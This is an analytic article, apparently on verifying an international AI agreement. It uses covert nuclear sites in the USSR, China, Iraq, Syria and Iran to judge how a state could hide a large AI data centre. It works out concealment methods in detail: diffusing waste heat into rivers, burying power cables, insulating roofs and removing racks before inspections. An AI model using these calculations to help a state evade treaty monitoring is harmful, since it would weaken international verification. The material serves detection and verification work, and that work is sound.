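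American analysts had identified the plant's purpose by early 1965. In January of that year, CIA's *Photographic Enlargements of the Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex, USSR* (1965) gave the agency's nuclear analysts close-ups of the site, which they had named after an old village nearby. Bukharin finds that by 1965 the United States had correctly identified every Soviet centre for making plutonium and enriched uranium. The Soviet Union therefore kept the plant's purpose uncertain for between three and six and a half years after production began, but it never hid the existence of a large secret project for long.

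The National Photographic Interpretation Center's *Dodonovo Atomic Energy Complex* (1970) shows how much analysts could eventually see outside the mountain. They identified a strip of housing and industry about 16 kilometres long and 2 wide, with heating plants, railway yards, greenhouses, two fire stations and the remains of a labour camp. They also traced two 35-kilovolt power lines from a substation to the underground area, and steam pipes from the heating plants to the tunnel entrances. The released text does not mention spoil, warm water or gaps in the river ice. Gaps in the ice would have been poor evidence by then anyway, because water from a new hydroelectric dam above Krasnoyarsk kept a long stretch of the river open in winter.

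For years, analysts could not tell what one walled factory in the city made. It stood above ground, and they could see its cooling tower, its cranes and the railway wagons that came and went, but an ordinary roof hid the work inside. It may have been the satellite works, since Krasnoyarsk-26 also built satellites.

The signs that revealed the plant's connections are more useful for detecting a data centre than they were for detecting a reactor. A reactor makes its own heat from a small weight of fuel. Diakov estimates that each of the three largest reactors at Tomsk, which had the same design power as those at Krasnoyarsk, discharged more than 1,200 tonnes of fuel a year, or a little over three tonnes a day, which a few railway wagons could carry. A data centre needs all its energy as electricity. A pair of 35-kilovolt lines would usually supply well under 150 MW, so a buried data centre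 of that size would need heavier lines or its own power station, perhaps also underground, with a fuel supply and an exhaust.

### What the rock hid

Analysts could learn more about the reactors at Tomsk, which were above ground, than about those inside the mountain at Krasnoyarsk. A U-2 photographed the site at Tomsk in clear weather in August 1957, and the pictures showed two reactors, a power station, a plant for separating uranium isotopes and an unfinished plant for extracting plutonium. The following year, the Soviet Union showed a film about a new "Siberian" atomic power station at a conference in Geneva. In *Somewhere in Siberia*, Lowenhaupt explains how American analysts matched the film to the photographs and used both to work out the reactor's design.

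Lowenhaupt could estimate the station's efficiency from its cooling towers. Soviet technical books showed that each tower of this type disposed of 200 to 220 MW of heat. He expected three to be in use, which meant that the station was releasing at least 600 MW of heat to produce 100 MW of electricity. Its efficiency was therefore about 15%, not the 22% that the Soviet delegation had announced. This supported American reactor experts' view that the station's main purpose was to make plutonium. Other analysts counted about 2,100 fuel positions on the control panels in the film, about 5% more than the 2,001 channels Diakov later gave for the reactor.

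The reactors at Krasnoyarsk lay under at least 200 metres of rock and used a river for cooling, so analysts had no cooling towers to count or reactor buildings to measure. The rock hid the plant's layout and the best outward evidence of how much plutonium the reactors were making and whether they were working properly. Under an AI agreement, inspectors might similarly be able to show that a mountain contained something large, but not whether it held 20,000 H100-equivalents or 200,000.

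But ordinary buildings also hid much about output. Bukharin writes that by 1965 the United States had fairly accurate estimates of the electricity going into Soviet uranium enrichment plants, from photographs and a study of the power grid, but did not know how efficiently the plants used it. It also missed the Soviet move to centrifuges, a much more economical way to enrich uranium. An official estimate in July 1964 described significant production by centrifuges as unlikely, although the Soviet Union completed its first industrial centrifuge plant that year. An analyst who knows a data centre's power supply but not its chips could similarly misjudge how much computing it does.

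Nuclear plants also leave traces of the material they handle. In 1956 a CIA officer obtained a fur hat from a man who had recently lived in Tomsk, and a laboratory found slightly enriched uranium on it. Computers release nothing comparable, so investigators of a buried data centre would have to rely more on information from its suppliers and staff.

### Releasing heat into a river

Soviet planners had worried from the start that heat would give their plants away. Bukharin quotes a November 1945 letter from Igor Kurchatov, the scientific head of the atomic project, who feared that steam from the first plutonium plant's cooling towers would reveal it, especially in winter, because the water in them would be at about 80°C. He proposed moving the plant to a lake, which could absorb the heat without cooling towers. The main objection was that pilots could use the lake as a landmark. Kurchatov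 replied that this part of the Urals had many lakes of similar shape, and the government built the plant at the lake.

Krasnoyarsk-26 also used the Yenisei for cooling. River water passed through two of the reactors once and went straight back, a practice that Bellona says continued until 1992. At their upgraded power, these two reactors gave off about 4,000 MW of heat. The third reactor also heated the city.

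The Yenisei's average flow near Krasnoyarsk is roughly 3,000 cubic metres a second. If a data centre released 150 MW into a river of that size, and the heat mixed completely, the water would warm by:

150,000,000 ÷ (3,000 × 4,180,000) ≈ 0.012°C

No satellite could distinguish this from the river's natural variation. Even the two reactors would have warmed the river by only about 0.3°C if their heat had mixed through the whole flow. Mixing takes time, so the table gives the warming when the heat has reached only part of the flow.

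| Part of the river that has mixed with the discharge | Warming from 150 MW | Warming from 4,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| All of it (3,000 m³/s) | 0.012°C | 0.32°C |
| 4% (120 m³/s) | 0.30°C | 8.0°C |
| 1% (30 m³/s) | 1.2°C | 32°C |

A data centre's discharge would therefore have to mix with about 4% of the river before the warming fell to 0.3°C, the level Teague and colleagues treat as natural variation. If 3.6 cubic metres of water a second carried away the heat, the water at the outlet would be about 10°C warmer than the river. The reactors' discharge was probably much hotter. Diakov reports that one 600 MW reactor at the Urals plant used 7,000 cubic metres of water an hour, which left at up to 95°C. If the two Krasnoyarsk reactors worked at similar temperatures, they released about 13 cubic metres of nearly boiling water a second.

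Discharged water can also travel a long way before it mixes across a wide river. Scientists surveying the Yenisei in 1990 found that radioactivity from the plant, which discharges on the right bank, was higher on that side for 250 kilometres downstream. Some of the radioactivity was in the mud, so it is only a rough guide to how the water moved. Heat, unlike radioactive metals, also escapes into the air as it travels. Still, an operator who wanted to hide the discharge could not just release it at the bank. A long pipe with many small openings, laid across the river bed, would mix the heat much sooner, but the builders would have to lay it without attracting attention. A small river would not help them much, because at a flow of 30 cubic metres a second, even complete mixing would leave the water 1.2°C warmer.

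The heat could also warm a town. In *The Cessation of Production of Weapons-Grade Plutonium in Russia*, Diakov describes the last Krasnoyarsk-26 reactor as the only source of heat for about 70,000 people. Russia kept it running until April 2010, in its later years at reduced power and only for heating. Warm buildings in a Siberian town look normal in thermal images. But a town needs less heat in summer, when a data centre would still produce as much. Water from computers is also usually too cool to heat a town without heat pumps.

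### Project 816

China's attempt began with an economy-wide policy to move heavy industry and weapons production away from the coast and the northern border to the remote interior, known as the Third Line. Mao Zedong's government, which feared war with the United States and later with the Soviet Union, started the move in 1964. Planners told factories to disperse and stay concealed near mountains, with the most important ones in caves. Many plants ended up strung along narrow valleys, with poor roads and long distances between related workshops.

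Project 816 was to be a plutonium plant inside a mountain at Baitao, near Fuling in south-western China. The Wu River beside it would have supplied the cooling water. Zhou Enlai, the prime minister, approved the project in 1966 and work began the following year. In all, more than 60,000 people worked on it, many of them military engineers. They dug more than 20 kilometres of tunnels and a reactor hall almost 80 metres high, and more than 70 of them died. These figures come from Chinese accounts published since the government declassified the project in 2002, and outsiders have had little chance to check them.

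The government stopped building Project 816 in 1984, when about 85% of construction was complete and it had spent about 740 million yuan, or roughly $320 million at that year's exchange rate. By then China's leaders no longer expected a major war, wanted to shift spending from the military to the civilian economy, and had other sources of plutonium. China had begun building a surface plant at Guangyuan two years after it started Project 816, and the Guangyuan reactor was running by about 1973. The organisation at Baitao turned to making fertiliser, and part of the underground complex opened to tourists in 2010.

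Project 816 is weak evidence of how well a mountain hides a working plant. No reactor ever ran there, so the site had no waste heat to dispose of, and its secrecy from the Chinese public until 2002 does not show that foreign intelligence was unaware of it. The project is better evidence of how long such a plant can take to build, and of the risk that the need for it will disappear before it is finished.

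The Soviet Union was faster, but it still needed eight and a half years from the order to the first reactor at Krasnoyarsk. At Tomsk, which was built on the surface, the first reactor took about six and a half years, counting from the spring of 1949, when a German prisoner saw some 12,000 convicts start work. The first Krasnoyarsk reactor was also designed for more than three times the power of the first one at Tomsk, so burial does not explain the whole difference. Modern tunnelling machines would shorten the digging, and a data centre needs neither a reactor hall nor a chemical plant. Even so, a state that began a new cavern only after signing an AI agreement could spend years on it before installing any chips. Foreign analysts could use that time to photograph the work and question people who left.

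## Disguised power and cooling: Iraq before 1991 and Syria before 2007

Digging into a mountain takes years, and the power lines and pipes still have to come out somewhere. Iraq in the 1980s and Syria in the 2000s instead put large buildings on open ground and hid the power and water connections that analysts could have used to work out what the buildings were for.

### Tarmiya and Ash Sharqat

A calutron turns a uranium compound into a beam of charged particles and bends it with a magnet. The lighter uranium atoms needed for weapons curve slightly more than the heavier ones and land in a separate collector. Each machine collects very little, so a useful plant needs dozens of them, and their electromagnets, beams and vacuum pumps use a lot of electricity. The United States enriched uranium this way during the Second World War and gave up the method soon afterwards. Iraq revived it in the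 1980s.

Iraq's main plant was at Tarmiya, on the Tigris north of Baghdad, and a duplicate was under construction further north at Ash Sharqat. According to Physics Today (1992), both were meant for industrial-scale enrichment. Tarmiya had room for 90 separators, and Iraq did not try to hide its buildings. But the Federation of American Scientists notes that the site had no security fence and no visible electricity supply. Inspectors later found that its power came through a 30-kilovolt underground cable from a 150 MW substation several kilometres away. The site needed no fence because it lay inside a large military zone, which kept strangers out without drawing attention to any one building. Iraq also fitted three stages of filters to a workshop that recovered uranium from used parts, so that almost no trace of the uranium would escape.

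Buying equipment abroad also risked exposing the programme. *Case Studies of Illicit Procurement Networks*, from exportcontrols.info, lists orders for about 100 rough-machined parts from a Polish company, 230 from a Chinese one and 2,100 smaller pieces from an Italian one. Iraq built its own power supplies because it feared that foreign orders for them would be noticed. A state hiding a data centre could likewise make its own transformers and pumps, but very few countries can make their own AI chips.

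Before the war, satellites could photograph Tarmiya as easily as any other factory, but the pictures lacked the features that analysts associated with a secret enrichment plant. The Middle East Policy Council's *How Saddam Almost Built His Bomb* describes two beliefs that made the plant easier to miss. Intelligence agencies assumed that calutrons needed so much space and power that satellites would detect any such project early. Neither Russia nor the United States thought that a country would choose such an outdated method, although the details had been in declassified American documents for decades. Analysts were therefore not looking for calutrons, and Tarmiya's lack of an obvious power supply gave them little reason to suspect any there.

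People searching for hidden AI data centres could make a similar mistake if they assumed that a state would use only the newest chips.

### A defector, a convoy and a field of magnets

After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council ordered it to give up any nuclear weapons programme and admit inspectors. A team of 34 people from 20 countries made the first visit from 15 to 21 May, according to the *Rapport global sur les deux premières inspections des capacités nucléaires de l’Iraq* (1991) by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

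Tarmiya was on the team's list from the start. In recollections published by PNNL, an American government laboratory, one inspector says the team chose it because it had heavy industrial buildings with "lots of electrical power". This is hard to reconcile with the account of a site with no visible supply. Intelligence agencies may have traced the cable by then, or the inspector may be adding something the team learned later. The inspectors could not establish what the bombed plant had been for just by walking through it.

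Iraq had taken apart its calutrons, of which the IAEA had no record, before the inspectors came. It still seemed cooperative at first. IAEA Bulletin (1992) reports that Iraqi staff readily showed inspectors the farmland pits where they had buried highly enriched reactor fuel during the bombing. But the IAEA already had a record of that fuel, so Iraq had little to gain by hiding it.

An Iraqi engineer had defected and told American officials about the calutrons. This explained satellite pictures of crews moving large, heavy discs between sites. The discs were parts of the magnets. During the second inspection, from 22 June to 3 July, Iraqi guards stopped a team under David Kay from entering sites thought to hold the equipment. At Fallujah on 28 June, team members photographed lorries driving away with it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted to the programme in early July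 and later laid the parts out in a field for inspection. The exportcontrols.info photograph shows rows of iron pole pieces and coils there.

Satellites therefore helped expose the programme only after a human source had explained what analysts were looking at. Even then, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium* says that uncovering the main parts of Iraq's work took many years and reassessments.

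Catching a state moving AI hardware would be harder. A 150 MW data centre with 100 kW racks would have at most 1,500 of them, which 150 ordinary lorries could take away if each carried ten. The pipes, cables and pumps would take much longer to remove.

Iraq had been under IAEA inspection all along, but the inspectors' job was to check the sites it had declared. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) finds that this system repeatedly failed to detect undeclared sites, and that Iraq's near-success persuaded governments to strengthen it greatly. The strongest version now in wide use makes it easier for inspectors to visit suspicious places. It has had no known major failure, but few states have tried to cheat under it, so it has not been tested much. An AI agreement that covered only declared data centres would have the same weakness as the original system.

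### The box on the Euphrates

Syria's reactor at Al Kibar, in the eastern province of Deir ez-Zor, was smaller than Tarmiya and much more carefully disguised. It was designed to make plutonium in a gas-cooled graphite core, like North Korea's reactor at Yongbyon, and to produce about 25 MW of heat. Syria probably began building it in 2001, with North Korean help. Israel bombed it on 6 September 2007, before any fuel was loaded.

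In April 2008, American officials explained how Syria had disguised its reactor, in the *Background Briefing with Senior U.S. Officials on Syria’s Covert Nuclear Reactor* (2008). The building stood in a canyon, and an earth bank blocked the view from the canyon floor. Once the reactor hall was complete, the builders added thin outer walls and a light roof, which hid the stepped outline of a Yongbyon-type reactor inside a plain box. Much of the building was below ground. *Extensive Camouflage Dupes Experts* (2008), a news report on a study by David Albright and Paul Brannan, says that the main building looked small and shallow from the air.

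Yongbyon also has a tall, thin stack for venting gas and a broad cooling tower. Arms Control Wonk's *Syria's Short Stack* (2008) notes that neither was visible at Al Kibar. The Syrians planned to cool the reactor with river water instead of a tower. Pipes ran up the canyon from the Euphrates to an underground tank, from which pumps would have sent water through heat exchangers in the reactor building. Another pipe would have carried the warm water back to the river, downstream of the intake.

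No overhead power lines led to or from the building. A reactor built only to make plutonium has no electricity to export, but it needs some for its pumps, and Syria had buried the high-voltage cables and transformers. Syria had also put no anti-aircraft weapons around the site, which made Al Kibar look unimportant but left the reactor undefended once Israel identified it.

### What the satellites had recorded

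American intelligence learned about the project in stages. Reports from 2001 on described contacts between North Korean nuclear officials and senior Syrians, and by 2003 analysts thought the contacts probably concerned nuclear work. In 2005 they received indications of a joint project somewhere in Deir ez-Zor. They searched satellite images of the region only after that, and found a large, unidentified building near the river.

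The officials said it was hard to tell from the images what the building was for. The only good older images showed it with its exterior already finished, so they had no good images from when the reactor hall was still recognisable. Today's commercial archives would probably include some of the construction.

The breakthrough came in the spring of 2007, when the United States acquired dozens of handheld photographs of the building's interior and exterior. Some dated from before the false walls went up. They showed the steel liner of the reactor vessel and the pattern of tubes for fuel and control rods in its top, which resembled the pattern at Yongbyon. Analysts then matched the windows, doors and holes in the walls with those in the satellite pictures. They also traced a ventilation duct from a room inside the building to its opening in the overhead image. The satellite pictures could not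 have identified the reactor on their own, but they confirmed that the photographs came from this building.

The American officials would not say who had taken or obtained the photographs. Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026) retells an account by the journalist David Makovsky, in which Israeli agents entered the Vienna home of the head of Syria's atomic energy commission in early March 2007 and copied the photographs from a computer in less than an hour. Amos Yadlin, who then led Israeli military intelligence, has since confirmed only that the pictures followed "an operation with a Syrian scientist". He rated Israel's knowledge of Syrian nuclear work in 2006 at five or six out of 100.

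Syria's security had otherwise been strict. The general in charge did not trust electronic communications and sent sensitive messages on paper, in wax-sealed envelopes carried by motorcycle couriers. Specialists visited the site for one task at a time and learned nothing outside their own field. A single computer seems to have undone much of this secrecy. Keeping a data centre's plans off computers would be even harder, because its operators need detailed records of its racks, cables and faults.

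At the briefing, the officials said they had high confidence that the building was a reactor and that North Korea and Syria had long cooperated on nuclear matters. At the time of the strike they had only medium confidence that North Koreans were helping to build the reactor, although this rose afterwards. They believed that its plutonium was for weapons because they could think of no other use for it. They had low confidence in this, however, because they had not found the rest of a weapons programme. Investigators of a hidden data centre would face a similar problem, because photographs of the racks could prove that it held AI chips but not that anyone had used them for a forbidden project.

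### Syria's denial and the excavation

President Bashar al-Assad told the BBC that the site was an unfinished military building with nobody in it. In an interview reported by the Associated Press (2008), he asked whether it was logical to leave a nuclear site in the open, under the watch of satellites, without anti-aircraft guns. He cleverly used parts of the disguise as evidence that the site was not nuclear.

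But Syria behaved suspiciously after the strike. Crews removed equipment at night or under tarpaulins, and on 10 October 2007 they blew up what remained. The explosion destroyed the light outer walls but exposed the heavy concrete structures around the reactor, which American analysts could then compare with their photographs. By the end of the month Syria had covered the remains with earth, and later put a new building on top.

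Independent analysts also found the site in October, in a commercial image from 10 August. Albright and Brannan (2007), in *Suspect Reactor Construction Site in Eastern Syria*, identified a tall building about 780 metres from the Euphrates and a pump station on the bank. They had searched a large stretch of the river, but they knew from news of the raid that there was something to find. The timing also helped, because Syria had left the most revealing connection, the pump house and pipeline, until last and had finished it only in August.

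IAEA inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and Syria then refused further access. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) concluded that the building was "very likely" a reactor. Part of the case rested on uranium particles in samples from the site, which Syria attributed to Israeli missiles and the IAEA thought unlikely to have come from them. The rest was mostly about plumbing and power:

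- **Cooling:** The pumps could remove 25 MW of heat. Syria said that the building was for missiles, which would not have needed them.
- **Destination of the water:** Syria said that the pumps supplied a water treatment plant about 5 kilometres away. Before the bombing they were not connected to it. Afterwards, Syria took out sections of the return pipe and laid a new pipe to the plant.
- **Electricity:** Syria said that the area's supply was too poor for a reactor. Inspectors saw buried high-voltage equipment, and all the river pumps were running.

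The treatment plant did not need a new supply either. SIPRI's *Water supply to the Syrian bombed site* (2015) points out that the plant already had its own pipeline from the Euphrates, clearly visible in images from 2004. The paper still called Al Kibar an "alleged reactor" four years after the IAEA's assessment.

The question stayed open until the Assad government fell in December 2024. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Confirms Uranium Samples From Syria* (2025) reported processed uranium in samples from three places connected with the reactor. In July 2026 the new government told the IAEA about another site, and inspectors came the following month. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour* (2026) describes their confidential findings. Excavators had uncovered cooling equipment "consistent with that of a nuclear reactor", and the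 newly declared site held about 73 tonnes of natural uranium metal. Syria had also built a plant to make fuel and had planned to extract plutonium. The Brussels Times' *Nuclear reactor found in Syria was likely used to produce weapons* (2026) quotes the IAEA's director general as saying that the reactor was almost complete and lacked only its fuel. Liechtenstein's *UN nuclear watchdog board wraps up probe into Syria’s past* (2026) reports that the IAEA's board closed the investigation on 9 September.

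Syria hid the purpose of the reactor building for about six years, but kept its uranium from inspectors for 19 years after the bombing. As solid metal, 73 tonnes of uranium would occupy just under 4 cubic metres, and in storage it needs neither power nor cooling. It may not have been a secret from everyone, since Axios' *UN inspectors visit undeclared Syrian nuclear sites for first time* (2026) reports that Israel and the United States had been watching one suspected store, "Site 99", for two years. Unplugged AI chips in a warehouse would also need neither power nor cooling, but a state would get no computing from them until it switched them on.

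### The same disguises at 150 MW

Neither country had to hide a site running at full power. Syria's Al Kibar never ran. Iraq's Tarmiya started eight of its 90 separators in September 1990, and the bombing began the following January. If the whole 150 MW substation was meant for the separators, eight of them would have used about 13 MW.

| | Tarmiya | Al Kibar | Data centre with 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
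| Electricity at full power | Up to 150 MW | Probably a few MW | 150 MW |
| Heat at full power | Up to 150 MW | About 25 MW | 150 MW |
| Actual operation | Eight of 90 separators, for about four months | None | Continuous |

Tarmiya is the better precedent for the power supply, because its electrical load may have been as large. Burying the cables would still work. At 30 kilovolts, 150 MW requires a current of:

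150,000,000 ÷ (1.73 × 30,000) ≈ 2,900 amps

A large underground circuit carries roughly 500 to 1,000 amps, so a data centre would need three to six of them side by side. At 132 kilovolts, the current falls to about 660 amps and one circuit might be enough. The open trench would be visible, and in a desert the scar could last for years, but builders dig trenches for many ordinary reasons.

Al Kibar is more useful as a precedent for cooling. If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing 25 MW of heat takes about 0.6 cubic metres of water a second, and removing 150 MW takes 3.6. At a speed of 2 metres a second, the smaller flow needs a pipe about 0.6 metres wide and the larger flow one about 1.5 metres wide. Irrigation projects use pipes of the larger size, so the intake would need a believable explanation but no unusual engineering.

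The warm water would be harder to explain than the pipe. In 1987 Turkey promised to let an average of at least 500 cubic metres of water a second flow into Syria along the Euphrates. At that flow, the discharge from a 150 MW data centre would have to mix with about a quarter of the river before the warming fell to 0.3°C. Al Kibar's discharge would have had to mix with only about 4%. Nobody had a chance to look for a warm patch at Al Kibar, so its success is not evidence either way on whether Syria could have hidden one.

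A false roof would be of limited use to a data centre, which already looks like a plain box if there is no cooling equipment on top. If water carries the heat away, the real roof need not look warm either. By Koopmanschap and Barten's estimate, 100,000 H100-equivalents would fit into about 20,000 square metres. A well-insulated roof loses about 0.2 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside. With the room 20 degrees warmer than the night air, the whole roof would lose:

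0.2 × 20 × 20,000 = 80,000 watts

That is 80 kW, or about 0.05% of the site's heat. It is probably too little to make the roof stand out in thermal infrared imagery. The operator would have to cool the air inside with water as well and avoid large vents.

Leaving out fences and air defences would be a smaller sacrifice for a data centre's builder than it was for Iraq or Syria, since most warehouses have no air defences anyway. Valuable chips do need guarding, but a military base or a large industrial estate could provide security without a separate perimeter.

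The substation would be harder to disguise. It can stand several kilometres away and connect by buried cable, as at Tarmiya, but it must still carry the full load. Analysts could compare its capacity with the needs of the towns and factories it appears to serve, and notice that 150 MW was unaccounted for. At Tarmiya, this problem would have grown as operators switched on the remaining 82 separators. The gap would be conspicuous in a thinly populated area, but less so in an industrial region or beside a factory whose normal load could mask the computing.

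## Iran's buried enrichment plants

Iraq's calutrons might have needed 150 MW at full power. Iran chose gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium with far less electricity. A centrifuge is a thin upright cylinder that spins uranium hexafluoride gas at very high speed. The heavier uranium atoms drift towards the wall, so the gas nearer the middle contains slightly more uranium-235, the lighter isotope needed for weapons. Each machine enriches the gas only slightly, so engineers connect hundreds or thousands in cascades, with each stage feeding the next. Iran has run centrifuges in a city workshop, in covered pits in the desert and under a mountain, and foreign governments have watched its nuclear work closely for most of that time.

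### Pits in the desert and a clock company

Iran began building a large enrichment plant near Natanz, in the desert south of Tehran, in about 2001. It planned to install more than 50,000 centrifuges, most of them in two underground halls of about 25,000 square metres each. The builders dug pits, put up concrete halls inside them and covered the halls with earth. This is quicker than tunnelling out a cavern, but satellites can photograph the outline of the halls until the roofs go on.

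In August 2002 the National Council of Resistance of Iran, an exiled opposition group, revealed the Natanz site at a press conference in Washington. The group said Iran was passing the project off as an effort to stop the spread of the desert, and thought the site would make nuclear fuel. It is still unclear where the exiles got their information, and American intelligence had reportedly been watching the site already. David Albright's Institute for Science and International Security then obtained commercial satellite images and argued in December that Natanz was an enrichment plant. The images showed the halls still under construction, and a desert project had no obvious use for huge buried rooms.

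IAEA inspectors first saw Natanz in February 2003. The builders later added more concrete and a thick layer of earth over the enrichment halls. The purpose of the halls was public by then, so the extra cover must have been meant to protect them from bombs.

Natanz also led the inspectors to Kalaye Electric, a Tehran company that had supposedly made clocks and watches. Iran admitted in early 2003 that the workshop had produced centrifuge parts, but said nobody had used uranium there. Iran let inspectors see the premises that spring but refused to let them take samples until August. When they returned, they noticed that workers had altered the building considerably.

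Despite the alterations, laboratories found particles of both low-enriched and highly enriched uranium on cloths that inspectors had wiped over surfaces. Iran's declared material could not explain them. In October Iran conceded that it had tested centrifuges with uranium at Kalaye Electric between 1999 and 2002. It blamed the highly enriched particles on second-hand parts from abroad, and in 2005 the IAEA found that samples of Pakistani equipment largely supported this. The sampling had exposed Iran's lie about the tests, but it had also raised the probably mistaken suspicion that Iran had already made highly enriched uranium itself.

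Satellites played no part in this discovery. A small workshop in a city has few signatures, and renovating one is not suspicious in itself. The AI equivalent would be a few racks of chips in an office block, enough for experiments but far too few for a large training run. If the operator had already removed the racks, the best remaining evidence might be cables and pipes much too large for an ordinary office.

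### Fordow

Iran put its next plant, Fordow, inside a mountain at a Revolutionary Guard base near Qom. The plant is under roughly 80 to 90 metres of rock and had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. On 21 September 2009 Iran told the IAEA in a letter that it was building a second enrichment plant, without saying where. Four days later the leaders of the United States, Britain and France announced that they already knew about the site. American officials believed Iran had written only because it had learned that the site was no longer secret.

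The officials said they had been watching the mountain for several years. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, said the agency had known about the site since 2006, and that Iran had moved an anti-aircraft battery there, which was a sign of something important. Syria avoided drawing attention in this way at Al Kibar. The officials said they became confident only in early 2009 that Fordow was an enrichment plant. Iran had dug many tunnels for its armed forces, and an entrance looks much the same whether it leads to missiles or to centrifuges. If these dates are right, it took about three years to identify the plant after the site was noticed. But the dates come from governments that wanted to appear well informed and have not disclosed what convinced them.

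President Obama said that the plant's "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful programme. Three thousand of Iran's early centrifuges would need decades to enrich one year's fuel for a large power reactor, but could enrich enough uranium for a bomb in about two years. This argument depended on knowing roughly how many centrifuges the plant would hold, which a satellite could not have detected through the rock.

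After the announcement, analysts reviewed archived pictures of the mountain. The IAEA found signs of construction between 2002 and 2004, and again from 2006. Iran replied that the first tunnels were general-purpose shelters and that its nuclear agency had taken over the site only in the second half of 2007. Analysts could date the digging from the pictures but could not tell what the tunnels were originally meant for.

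The date mattered because of a rule about when a state must declare a new plant. IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions* (2026) describes two versions of the rule. The original required design information about 180 days before nuclear material arrived, while the modified version requires it as soon as a state decides to build. Iran said that it had gone back to the original version in March 2007, which would have made Fordow's late declaration legal. The IAEA did not accept that Iran could do this on its own, and if Iran had chosen the site for enrichment in 2006, the modified version still applied at that point even by Iran's account. If an AI agreement used a rule like the original one, a state could spend years building an undeclared data centre and declare it only when someone found it, without breaking any rule.

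Inspectors entered Fordow in October 2009 and kept visiting until 2025. During those years the rock protected the plant but made little difference to what the IAEA knew. Access allowed inspectors to make discoveries that would have been impossible from outside the mountain. In January 2023, they noticed that Iran had changed the connections between two cascades without telling them. Samples from the same period contained particles enriched to 83.7%, close to weapons grade.

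### Shafts and substations

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Cook (2026), in *Images show mystery site near Pickaxe Mountain as Trump makes Iran threat*, reports that American bombers dropped 14 GBU-57s, the largest American bombs made for buried targets, on Fordow and Natanz. Burial had made the plants much harder to attack. Only one air force had such bombs and the aircraft to carry them, and even its crews did not rely on breaking through the rock.

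American bombers targeted Fordow's ventilation shafts. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the American Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the first bomb at each of two shafts was meant to knock off a concrete cap so that the next ones could fall down the shaft. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso note in *Update on Iran's Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that Iran had reinforced Fordow's ventilation shafts with concrete pads before the attack. At Natanz, Israel had already destroyed the above-ground substation and backup generators. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said the sudden loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges in the underground hall.

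A buried data centre would be more exposed in both respects. If it used air cooling, its operators could not cap the large air openings with concrete while the computers were running. Water cooling would remove most of these openings, but the site would still depend on a water intake, pumps and heavy power lines. An attacker who destroyed these could stop the computing within minutes without reaching the chips. The chips would probably survive, so the state could start again after repairs, but a temporary stop might satisfy a government that only wanted to interrupt a training run.

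The damage from the 2025 strikes is less certain than either side's statements suggest. President Trump said the enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated". The Institute for Science and International Security assessed that the attacks destroyed or disabled nearly 22,000 centrifuges, all those installed at three plants, according to Iran International. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, some centrifuges probably survived, possibly at a plant that inspectors never visited. These two assessments could both be right, because the 22,000 would not include machines in storage or at a fourth plant. But both are outside judgements, because no inspector has returned to any of the bombed sites.

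### Soil in the doorways

Much of Iran's most valuable uranium was in tunnels at Isfahan, a large complex that also makes nuclear fuel. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026) confirmed that Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20% and 60% there. Iran protected these tunnels cheaply, by filling their entrances with soil. UNB's *Iran likely filled tunnels at nuclear sites ahead of US strikes*, a report based on an AP story, describes satellite images of lorries tipping soil into the tunnels two days before the American attack. Afterwards, at least three of the four entrances had collapsed.

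Iran cleared and strengthened some of the entrances over the following months, then began burying them again. *New Activity at the Esfahan Nuclear Complex* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2026) found that the door to the middle tunnel was visible on 24 January 2026 and blocked by earth on 29 January. Six loaded dump trucks were lined up on the road. By 18 February, Iran had buried all three entrances that analysts were then tracking, according to *Satellite images Show Iran Repairing and Fortifying Sites Amid US Tensions* (Delrue, 2026). The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again ten days later. In June, *Iran seals uranium stockpiles, complicating US transfer plans* (Crissy, 2026) relayed a CNN report that Iran had also collapsed tunnels and laid mines at access points.

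The Institute for Science and International Security explains in The Jerusalem Post that the soil would dampen an air strike and slow special forces trying to seize the uranium. American intelligence sources in Crissy's report add that it could help Iran to claim that it cannot reach the material. The soil does not hide the tunnels. The lorries were easy to see, and analysts correctly took them as preparation for another attack.

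In January, Albright and colleagues thought it plausible that Iran was moving equipment into the tunnels behind the soil, but they could not tell how much work was going on inside. Sources also disagree about the condition of the complex. The Express Tribune (2026) describes it as having apparently survived the June 2025 attacks, while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites* calls it heavily damaged. The first may be describing the halls and the second the entrances.

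Backfilling entrances would suit a working data centre much less than it suits uranium, which can sit untouched for years. Cables and pipes could pass through the soil, but technicians would need a way in to repair faults. A state could still bury the entrances for a few weeks when tensions were high, if it accepted that more and more machines would fail.

Iran has also put a new roof on a bombed above-ground building at Isfahan. The building had probably made centrifuge parts before Israel destroyed it on 20 June 2025. Between December and January, Iran repaired the steel frame and added the roof, but no walls. Albright and colleagues suggest that Iran may have wanted to recover equipment unseen, or may simply have thought the building worth saving. They infer the building's purpose partly from a long, low annex that resembles one at a known centrifuge factory near Karaj. In 2022, the institute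 did not know where Iran had moved its production of centrifuge parts, and thought it might be in one of many existing buildings.

### A declared plant that nobody can find

On 12 June 2025 Iran declared a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Inspectors arranged to visit it the next day but cancelled when the bombing began that morning. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) quotes a confidential IAEA report from 13 November 2026, which says the agency still does not know the plant's "exact location" or whether it contains nuclear material. Diplomats believe the plant is in the tunnel complex, and the Institute for Science and International Security reached the same conclusion. Iran told the IAEA in February that the plant had come under military attack, but has not let anyone check.

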